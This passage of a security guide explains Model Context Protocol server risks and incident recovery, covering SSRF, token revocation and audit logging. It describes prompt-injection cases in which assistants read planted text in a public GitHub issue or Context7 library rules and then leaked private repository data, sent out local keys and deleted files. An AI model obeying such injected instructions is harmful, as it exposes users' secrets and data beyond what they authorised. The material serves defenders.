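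This was a researchers' demonstration, although JFrog calls it the first full takeover of a client machine "in a real-world scenario". The CVE record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), listed exploitation as "none" on the day of disclosure. Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw. JFrog also advises users to connect only to trusted servers over HTTPS, because encryption stops an attacker on the local network but not a hostile server.

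### Servers that send requests for an outsider

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to send a request that the attacker could not send directly. Suppose the document server has a tool that imports a web page. The vendor's internal network also contains an administration page that requires no password, because outsiders can't connect to it. An attack could run as follows:

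1. A hostile ticket asks Ana's assistant to import a page and gives the internal address of the administration page.
2. The model calls the import tool with that address.
3. The document server sends the request from inside the vendor's network, so the administration page answers.
4. The document server returns the answer as the tool's result, and the assistant may then send it out with another tool.

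An attacker with their own account at the document server could skip the ticket and call the tool directly. This is another confused deputy problem, because the attacker can use the server's position on the network. In a data centre, the attacker might instead obtain the vendor's cloud credentials.

*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reported that five organisations had corrected this type of flaw in their MCP servers. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had reported all five cases. He had argued in May that teams with no shared code would keep making this mistake.

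The Google case is the best documented publicly. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases sanitized user-supplied values but did not control redirects, which are replies that send a client to another address. A crafted path could make the approved service redirect the Toolbox to an internal address, and the Toolbox would follow the redirect without checking the destination. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google's fix checks addresses against lists of allowed and blocked ranges and guards against DNS rebinding.

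The other accounts come mainly from the researcher. One of the two documentation tools on JPMorgan's server fetched any address, while the other accepted only approved domains. JPMorgan introduced the flaw when it adapted the server from an AWS project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. He says the bank confirmed the finding and deployed a fix. Weaviate, a database company, restricted the affected settings to Google's own hosts. The French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang also corrected their servers. By his account, five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still had open findings.

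These cases show that well-resourced organisations make the mistake independently. They can't be used to estimate how common it is, because the researcher was looking for this flaw and the report doesn't say how many servers were tested in total. The flaw is not specific to MCP. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support*, which covers further cases in an Atlassian connector and in Microsoft's MarkItDown, describes it as an old web vulnerability in a new form. MCP adds a new way to trigger it, since a model may fill in the address after reading a stranger's text.

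### How to check an address before fetching it

Checking the tool's argument against a list of forbidden addresses is not enough. The argument usually contains a domain name, and the domain's owner decides which IP address it resolves to. With DNS rebinding, the name can resolve to a public address when the server checks it and to an internal one when the server connects. A redirect can also send the server to an internal address after the check.

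The researcher's draft guidance for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, therefore requires servers to check the numerical address at the moment of connection and to repeat the check for every redirect. In simplified code:

```python
def safe_fetch(url):
    for _ in range(5):
        ip = resolve(hostname(url))
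        if not is_public(ip):
            refuse_call()
        # Connect to the address just checked; do not look it up again
        reply = request(url, connect_to=ip, follow_redirects=False)
        if not reply.is_redirect:
            return reply
        url = absolute_address(reply.location, url)
    refuse_call()
```

If a faulty server looks up the name again in `request`, the earlier check gives no protection. If the server follows redirects automatically, it checks only the first address, which is close to what happened in Google's Toolbox.

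Syed also recommends limiting the server's connections through the operating system or a container, so that a mistake in this code doesn't expose the whole internal network. The MCP specification already says that servers MUST validate tool inputs, so Syed overstates the gap when he blames such flaws partly on a lack of binding security requirements in the protocol. But a developer could follow that general rule by checking that an argument is a well-formed address, without checking where it leads.

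### Private repositories exposed through a public issue

In May 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated a data leak through GitHub's official MCP server that did not depend on a flaw in the server's code. The researchers connected Claude Desktop to the server with a token that gave access to one user's public and private repositories. They then posted an issue (a bug report or request) in the public repository that contained instructions for an AI agent.

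When the user asked the assistant to look at the open issues, the model read the instructions and fetched information from the private repositories. It then put that information into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The attacker needed only a GitHub account and permission to post an issue.

Ana's assistant needs three servers for such a leak, but GitHub's server could return text from strangers, read private code and publish text by itself. The number of servers a user has is therefore a poor measure of the risk.

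GitHub accepted each call because the token allowed it. No check stopped the assistant from moving private data to a public place after it had read a stranger's text. Invariant Labs recommended restricting an agent to one repository per session. With that restriction, the hostile issue could still have influenced the model, but the agent could not have accessed the private repositories.

GitHub later added an optional lockdown mode to the server. In this mode, the server withholds content in public repositories that was written by anyone without permission to change the code there. This would have kept the hostile issue away from the model. The mode also hides ordinary bug reports written by outsiders, which are often what a maintainer wants the assistant to read.

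### Asana's exposure of data across customers

Asana, which makes project management software, launched an MCP server in May 2025. On 4 June, it discovered a bug that could show one customer's data to another customer's MCP users. This could happen without any action by an attacker, and Asana reported no sign that anybody had exploited the bug.

The bug might have exposed data belonging to about 1,000 customer organisations, but this is not a count of those whose data an outsider actually saw. Only data that an organisation's own MCP users had permission to access could leak, though this could include project details, comments and files.

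Asana's server did not reliably separate customers from one another. Asana described the bug's effect in its notices but not the code behind it, so it is unclear which step failed. The result resembles the example in which Marek read another firm's export. A customer could not have prevented this with narrower scopes for other users or better approval prompts, because the separation has to happen inside the vendor's server.

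Asana took the server offline, fixed the bug and restored the service on 17 June. It also reset the existing connections, so customers had to reconnect their assistants.

### Instructions relayed by Context7

Context7, a service run by the software company Upstash, gives coding assistants current documentation for software libraries. In March 2026, Noma Security disclosed a flaw in how Context7 passed on text from the people who list those libraries.

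The owner of a library's listing on Context7 could add custom rules with advice for AI assistants on how to use the library. Context7's MCP server delivered these rules together with the documentation. According to Noma, Context7 did not filter the rules, so an attacker could list a library and write hostile instructions in its rules. The attacker did not need to run a server or break into Context7.

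In Noma's demonstration, a developer asked a coding assistant for help with the attacker's library. The assistant received the rules from Context7 and followed them. It used its own tools to search for local files that contained passwords and keys, send their contents to a repository the attacker controlled, and delete files from the developer's machine. Context7 had no access to those files.

Checking Context7's publisher, package and tool descriptions would have revealed nothing wrong, because the hostile text arrived later in a tool result. The rules feature also made the attack more convincing than an instruction hidden in ordinary documentation, because rules were meant to tell the model what to do.

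The service passed on rules written by strangers without checking them, and the model received them as guidance from a source the developer trusted. Upstash added filtering for the rules before Noma published its account, but as with other filters, an attacker may be able to reword an instruction until it passes. Limiting which files the assistant can read and where it can send data would also have contained the demonstrated attack, regardless of what was in the rules.

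## Recovery after a server or its credentials are compromised

Uninstalling a hostile server stops its program but doesn't take back what the program has copied or undo what it has changed. OSV's record for `mcp-server-github`, one of the June 2026 packages that sent out details of the user's computer, includes advice from GitHub's advisory database. The advice is to treat any computer with the package as fully compromised and to use a different computer to replace all secrets stored on it. It also recommends removing the package but warns that other malicious software may remain.

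This advice goes further than the package's known behaviour requires, since the script OSV describes didn't collect keys or tokens. OSV also lists a hash of the script, so a firm could check whether it ran that exact file before deciding how much to replace. The advice is justified for malware like SANDWORM_MODE, which stole credentials and changed the settings of coding assistants.

### What uninstalling leaves behind

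If Ana's mail server turned out to be malicious, several things could outlast the package:

| What survives | Why it still matters | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied tokens | The attacker can use them from another computer | Revocation or expiry |
| Upstream grants | An MCP server's own token for another service still works | Revocation at that service |
| API keys and passwords | Many have no expiry date | Replacement at the service that issued them |
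| Altered host settings | The host may start another hostile server | Restoring settings from a trusted copy |
| Saved agent memory | The model may read a planted instruction in a later conversation | Deleting suspect entries |
| Other installed code | It can run without the host | Rebuilding the computer |

Upstream grants are easy to overlook because Model Context Protocol requires a server to use a separate token for each upstream service. If Ana cancels her assistant's access to the document server, the server may still hold a valid token for her files at the storage company. She has to cancel that token at the storage company.

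Some assistants have a memory, where they save notes from one conversation for use in later ones. Changing a password does not remove these notes. Suppose the hostile ticket causes Ana's assistant to save a note that all invoices should go to a new address. The note would remain after she disconnected the tracker, and the assistant might act on it weeks later.

### The order of work

These risks suggest an order for the firm's response:

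1. Isolate the laptop from the network, so that the malware can't send out more secrets or receive commands. If the compromised server is remote, block it in the host and at the gateway.
2. Preserve the logs, the host's settings and the installed package. A rebuild would destroy the copies on the laptop.
3. Revoke grants and replace keys from a clean machine. On the infected laptop, malware could read the new credentials as soon as Ana received them.
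4. Rebuild the laptop if hostile code ran on it, and restore only data and settings that someone has checked.
5. Inspect the connected services for changes the attacker made, such as a mail forwarding rule or an additional access key. These can give the attacker a way back in after the firm has replaced the original credentials.
6. Readmit a verified version of the server with new credentials.

Steps 2 and 3 conflict because copying the laptop's full disk could take hours, during which the attacker could keep reading tickets. The firm should therefore save the token identifiers and any logs that are about to expire, then revoke access. It can copy the rest afterwards, since the isolated laptop will still be available.

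### Revoking a token

Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, define a standard request by which a client cancels a token. For Ana's assistant, it might look like this, without the usual encoding:

```http
POST /revoke HTTP/1.1
Host: login.tracker.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

token=r1-7Qm2xVb9
&token_type_hint=refresh_token
&client_id=https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json
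```

A refresh token lets the client obtain new access tokens without asking Ana to sign in again, so it is usually more valuable than an access token. Under RFC 7009, the OAuth standard for token revocation, authorization servers MUST support revoking refresh tokens but only SHOULD support revoking access tokens. When a refresh token is revoked, an authorization server that supports both SHOULD also cancel all access tokens from the same approval. Revoking an access token doesn't necessarily cancel the refresh token, so the firm should submit the refresh token for revocation.

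To revoke a token, the client has to send that token in the request. If the assistant deletes its tokens without first revoking them when Ana removes the tracker, it can no longer revoke them, and the attacker's copies still work. Ana would then have to cancel the assistant's access on the tracker's account page, if there is one, or ask the vendor to do it.

A success response to a revocation request doesn't prove that the attacker has lost access, because the authorization server sends the same response for a token that was already invalid. Lodderstedt and colleagues also warn that an attacker could use a fake revocation address to collect valid tokens. The firm should get the address from the genuine authorization server, not from a suspect MCP server.

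"OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation" (RFC 7009) was designed mainly for cases such as a user logging out or uninstalling an application, and it says it isn't generally meant to counter token theft. This helps explain why it leaves so much to each authorization server's policy.

### How quickly revocation takes effect

The delay between revoking an access token and locking out the attacker depends on how the tracker server checks tokens. If it checks only the signature and expiry time of a self-contained token, the attacker can keep using a revoked token until it expires, unless the authorization server has another way to share revocations with the tracker server.

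The tracker server can instead query the authorization server about each token, a method called introspection. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, defines the response. For a working token, it says `"active": true` and may include the user, client, scopes and audience. For a revoked token, it is:

```json
{ "active": false }
```

To reduce traffic, the tracker server may cache a positive response. If it caches responses for five minutes, a revoked token may keep working for up to five minutes after it is revoked. Richer notes that highly sensitive services can turn caching off, although this sends more requests to the authorization server.

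An authorization server SHOULD NOT disclose anything about an inactive token except that it is inactive, so after a token is revoked, an investigator can no longer use introspection to find out whose it was. The firm has to get that information from a log or save it before revoking the token.

### Refresh-token rotation

With rotation, a refresh token works only once, and each use returns a new one. Model Context Protocol requires authorization servers to rotate refresh tokens for public clients, such as most desktop assistants. Suppose Ana's assistant and an attacker both hold the refresh token R1:

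1. The attacker uses R1 first and receives an access token and a new refresh token, R2.
2. Ana's assistant tries to use R1, and the authorization server refuses.
3. The authorization server can treat the second attempt as a sign of theft and cancel R2 as well.

If the authorization server skips the last step, rotation can help the attacker. Ana has to sign in again without knowing why, while R2 keeps working. If the assistant then asks the server to revoke R1, the server can report success because R1 is already invalid, but R2 may remain valid. The firm should therefore ask the vendor to cancel the whole grant, meaning everything that came from Ana's original approval.

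Rotation can't reveal a theft if only the attacker uses the token, for example because Ana has stopped using the assistant. Malware still on her laptop can also copy each new token as it arrives.

Each new refresh token could also have a new 30-day lifetime, which would let an attacker stay connected indefinitely. Aembit's *Refresh token support for MCP authorization flows* (2026) describes a product that addresses this with single-use refresh tokens and an "Absolute Token Lifetime", which limits how long a client can keep renewing access after it receives its first refresh token.

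### A theft discovered on day 8

The following timeline is invented. Ana's malicious mail server copies three credentials: a 60-minute access token for the tracker, a 30-day refresh token, and a mail account key with no expiry date. The tracker server checks access tokens by signature alone, and its authorization server doesn't rotate refresh tokens, although MCP requires rotation for desktop clients.

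| Time | Event | Attacker's access to the tracker | Attacker's access to mail | Ana's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0, 09:00 | The package copies the credentials | Yes | Yes | Works |
| Day 0, 10:00 | The copied access token expires | Yes, through the refresh token | Yes | Works |
| Day 8, 09:00 | The firm discovers the theft and isolates the laptop | Yes | Yes | Offline |
| Day 8, 09:10 | The firm saves the logs while the attacker obtains another access token | Yes | Yes | Offline |
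| Day 8, 09:20 | An administrator revokes the refresh token from a clean machine | Until 10:10 | Yes | Offline |
| Day 8, 09:30 | The mail provider replaces the key | Until 10:10 | No | Offline |
| Day 8, 10:10 | The last access token expires | No | No | Offline |
| Day 9 | Ana signs in on a rebuilt laptop | No | No | Works |

Uninstalling the package on day 8 would not have affected the attacker's access to the tracker or the mail. If the firm had done nothing else, the attacker could have renewed the tracker access for another 22 days, and the mail key would have worked until somebody replaced it.

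The attacker had access to the tracker for eight days and 70 minutes, and only the last 50 minutes came after the revocation. If the tracker server had used introspection without caching, the access would have ended at about 09:20. That would have helped, but discovering the theft one day earlier would have prevented far more. Rotation might have made earlier discovery possible, because Ana's assistant would have tried to renew its token within about an hour of the theft, and the authorization server could have noticed that somebody else had already used it.

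### Removing a user or server at the identity provider

Under Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA), the firm can use its identity provider to remove Ana's access to the tracker. Model Context Protocol's overview says this takes effect "immediately across all MCP clients". However, the vendor's authorization server issues the tracker's access tokens.

Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, a guide to the official Python kit, describes more limited control. When an access token expires, the client needs a new signed assertion (ID-JAG) from the identity provider, which can refuse to issue one. Neither the overview nor the guide describes how the identity provider could cancel an access token that the vendor has already issued, so "immediately" seems to apply only to new assertions. Existing access tokens work until they expire, unless the vendor revokes them.

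An assertion issued just before the removal could also still be exchanged for an access token just before it expires. If the vendor doesn't check with the identity provider again, the longest possible delay is:

```
longest delay = assertion lifetime + access token lifetime
```

The Model Context Protocol guide uses a five-minute lifetime for both the assertion and the access token, for a total of ten minutes. Anthropic suggests access tokens of about an hour, which would give about 65 minutes with a five-minute assertion. The examples in the ID-JAG draft by Parecki and colleagues use a five-minute assertion and a 24-hour access token, so Ana's access could last until 24 hours and five minutes after her removal. These are sample settings, so a firm has to ask each vendor what settings it uses.

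The draft recommends that the vendor issue no refresh token in this flow, because the client could use one to renew its access without returning to the identity provider. But the client may hold a refresh token from the identity provider itself, as Claude does. Anthropic says developers should treat that token as long-lived for now, because administrators can't yet apply their own lifetime policy to it. If it leaks, the firm should revoke it at the identity provider, which must then reject any request for a new assertion that uses it.

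Removing the tracker for all staff works the same way and has the same delay. It doesn't cancel static keys, connections that staff approved through the ordinary sign-in, or credentials that a compromised server holds for upstream services.

### Local packages, remote servers and leaked tokens

The amount of work depends on what the attacker controlled:

| | Malicious local package | Compromised remote server | Leaked access token |
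|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may have | Every secret that the user's account could read | Data, tokens and upstream credentials of many customers | Whatever the token's scopes allow at its audience |
| First step | Isolate the computer | Block the server | Revoke the grant |
| What needs rebuilding | The user's computer | The vendor's systems | Nothing, unless the leak came from a compromised system |
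| Who has to act | The user's firm and every service whose keys were exposed | The vendor, its customers and the upstream services | The authorization server's operator |

A malicious local package usually takes Ana's firm the most work to recover from, because the firm can't reliably tell from the package's tools what it stole, as with the hijacked `@squawk/mcp`. The firm has to list every secret on the laptop, including those for services unrelated to MCP. If Ana publishes software, it also has to check whether the malware used her account to infect her packages.

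If attackers compromised the document server instead, Ana's laptop would not normally need a rebuild. It might need one if the server exploited a flaw in the client, as in the `mcp-remote` case, or if the server's tool results led the assistant to run commands on the laptop.

The vendor has to replace the server's upstream credentials and the secret key that protects `requestState`. If the vendor replaces only the credentials, an attacker who has the key could still forge a record of a confirmation Ana never gave. Ana can cancel the document server's access to her files at the storage company, but if the server uses one shared service account, only the vendor or the storage company can cancel that account's access.

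A leaked access token is the easiest compromise to recover from, provided the firm finds out how it leaked. If the token was in a log, other tokens are probably there too, and revoking one doesn't stop the server from logging the next. The ID-JAG draft also supports tokens tied to a private key that the client holds. A thief who found only such a token in a log couldn't use it, but malware on the laptop might be able to use the key too.

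### Records that link a call to its effects

After the hostile ticket, the firm would want to know who authorised each call, what the assistant sent and what changed as a result. No single log is likely to hold all of this:

| Log | What it can record | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider, under EMA | User, client and permitted server | Tool calls |
| Authorization server | User, client, audience and token identifier | How the client used the token |
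| Host | User's request, text the model read, tool, arguments and approval | What the server did beyond the requested action |
| MCP server | User, client, tool, arguments and result | The text that led to the call |
| Upstream service | Account, action and affected data | The user, if the server uses a shared account |

An entry in the code server's log could connect several of these records:

```json
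{
  "time": "2026-10-07T09:12:04Z",
  "user": "ana-4410",
  "client_id": "https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json",
  "token_id": "b7e1c94d",
  "tool": "read_file",
  "arguments": { "path": "billing/keys.py" },
  "upstream_request": "req-88213",
  "trace_id": "4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736"
}
```

As with handles, the user and client should come from the verified token. `token_id` is the token's identifier, called `jti` in OAuth, not the token itself, so someone who reads the log can't use it to call the server. Richer makes the identifier, user and client fields optional, so developers need to check that their authorization server provides them. The arguments can contain private data, so the log needs its own access limits.

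A trace identifier is a random value that the host creates for one task and that every service involved copies into its log. Without it, investigators have to match log entries by time and account, which is unreliable if Ana runs several tasks at once with the same token. The `id` in an MCP message can't replace a trace identifier, because many clients may use the same numbers.

With a shared trace identifier, investigators can follow the task across three servers, from `get_ticket` to `read_file` to `send_mail`. They could also look for calls that used Ana's token but have no matching trace in the host's log. Such a call may have come from a thief using the token elsewhere, or the log may be incomplete.

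A trace identifier is not a credential, and an attacker can copy or invent one. It can show that the ticket and the later calls belonged to the same task, but not that the ticket caused the calls. To establish the cause, investigators need the text the model read and the order of events. If a malicious package read files directly, there may be no tool call to trace. In the `mcp-server-github` case, OSV lists the address that the script contacted, so a firm could search its network logs for connections to that address.

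### What the firm can undo

The firm can reverse many of an attacker's changes, for example by restoring deleted tickets from a backup, removing a forwarding rule or reverting code to an earlier version. It should first save a record of each change and check whether anything has already acted on it. For example, reverting malicious code in a repository doesn't remove a copy that an automated system has already released to customers.

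Disclosed data can't be recalled in this way. After Invariant Labs' assistant put private information in a public pull request, deleting the request would have hidden the information from later visitors, but anyone who had already copied it would still have it. Some disclosed data can be made useless. A company could invalidate unused password reset links in the emails that `postmark-mcp` copied, but any receipts would remain exposed. Investigators should therefore list the data that was disclosed as well as the settings that changed, because customers or regulators may need to be told.

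MCP's tool annotations don't indicate whether the harm a tool causes can be undone. A tool marked as destructive may delete a ticket that the vendor can restore within minutes, while a leak through a read-only tool may be permanent.

### Readmitting the server

The firm shouldn't reconnect a server just because its developer has published a newer version. It needs to know how the attacker got in and whether that route is closed. If the attacker used the developer's stolen publishing credentials, a new release from the same account could be malicious too.

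For a local package, the firm can compare the new version with the last known clean one, pin the new version and its dependencies in a lockfile, and run it in a container with a test account. For a remote server, the firm has to rely more on the vendor's explanation because it can't inspect the running code. In both cases, the host should show the tool definitions for approval again, and the server should receive new credentials with only the scopes it needs. Restoring the old settings file could bring back the old keys or a hostile server entry.

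OSV's recovery advice and the OAuth standards don't include recovery times, but the Asana incident provides one example. Asana restored its MCP server 13 days after the data exposure was discovered, though an affected customer may have needed longer to establish which of its projects outsiders had seen.
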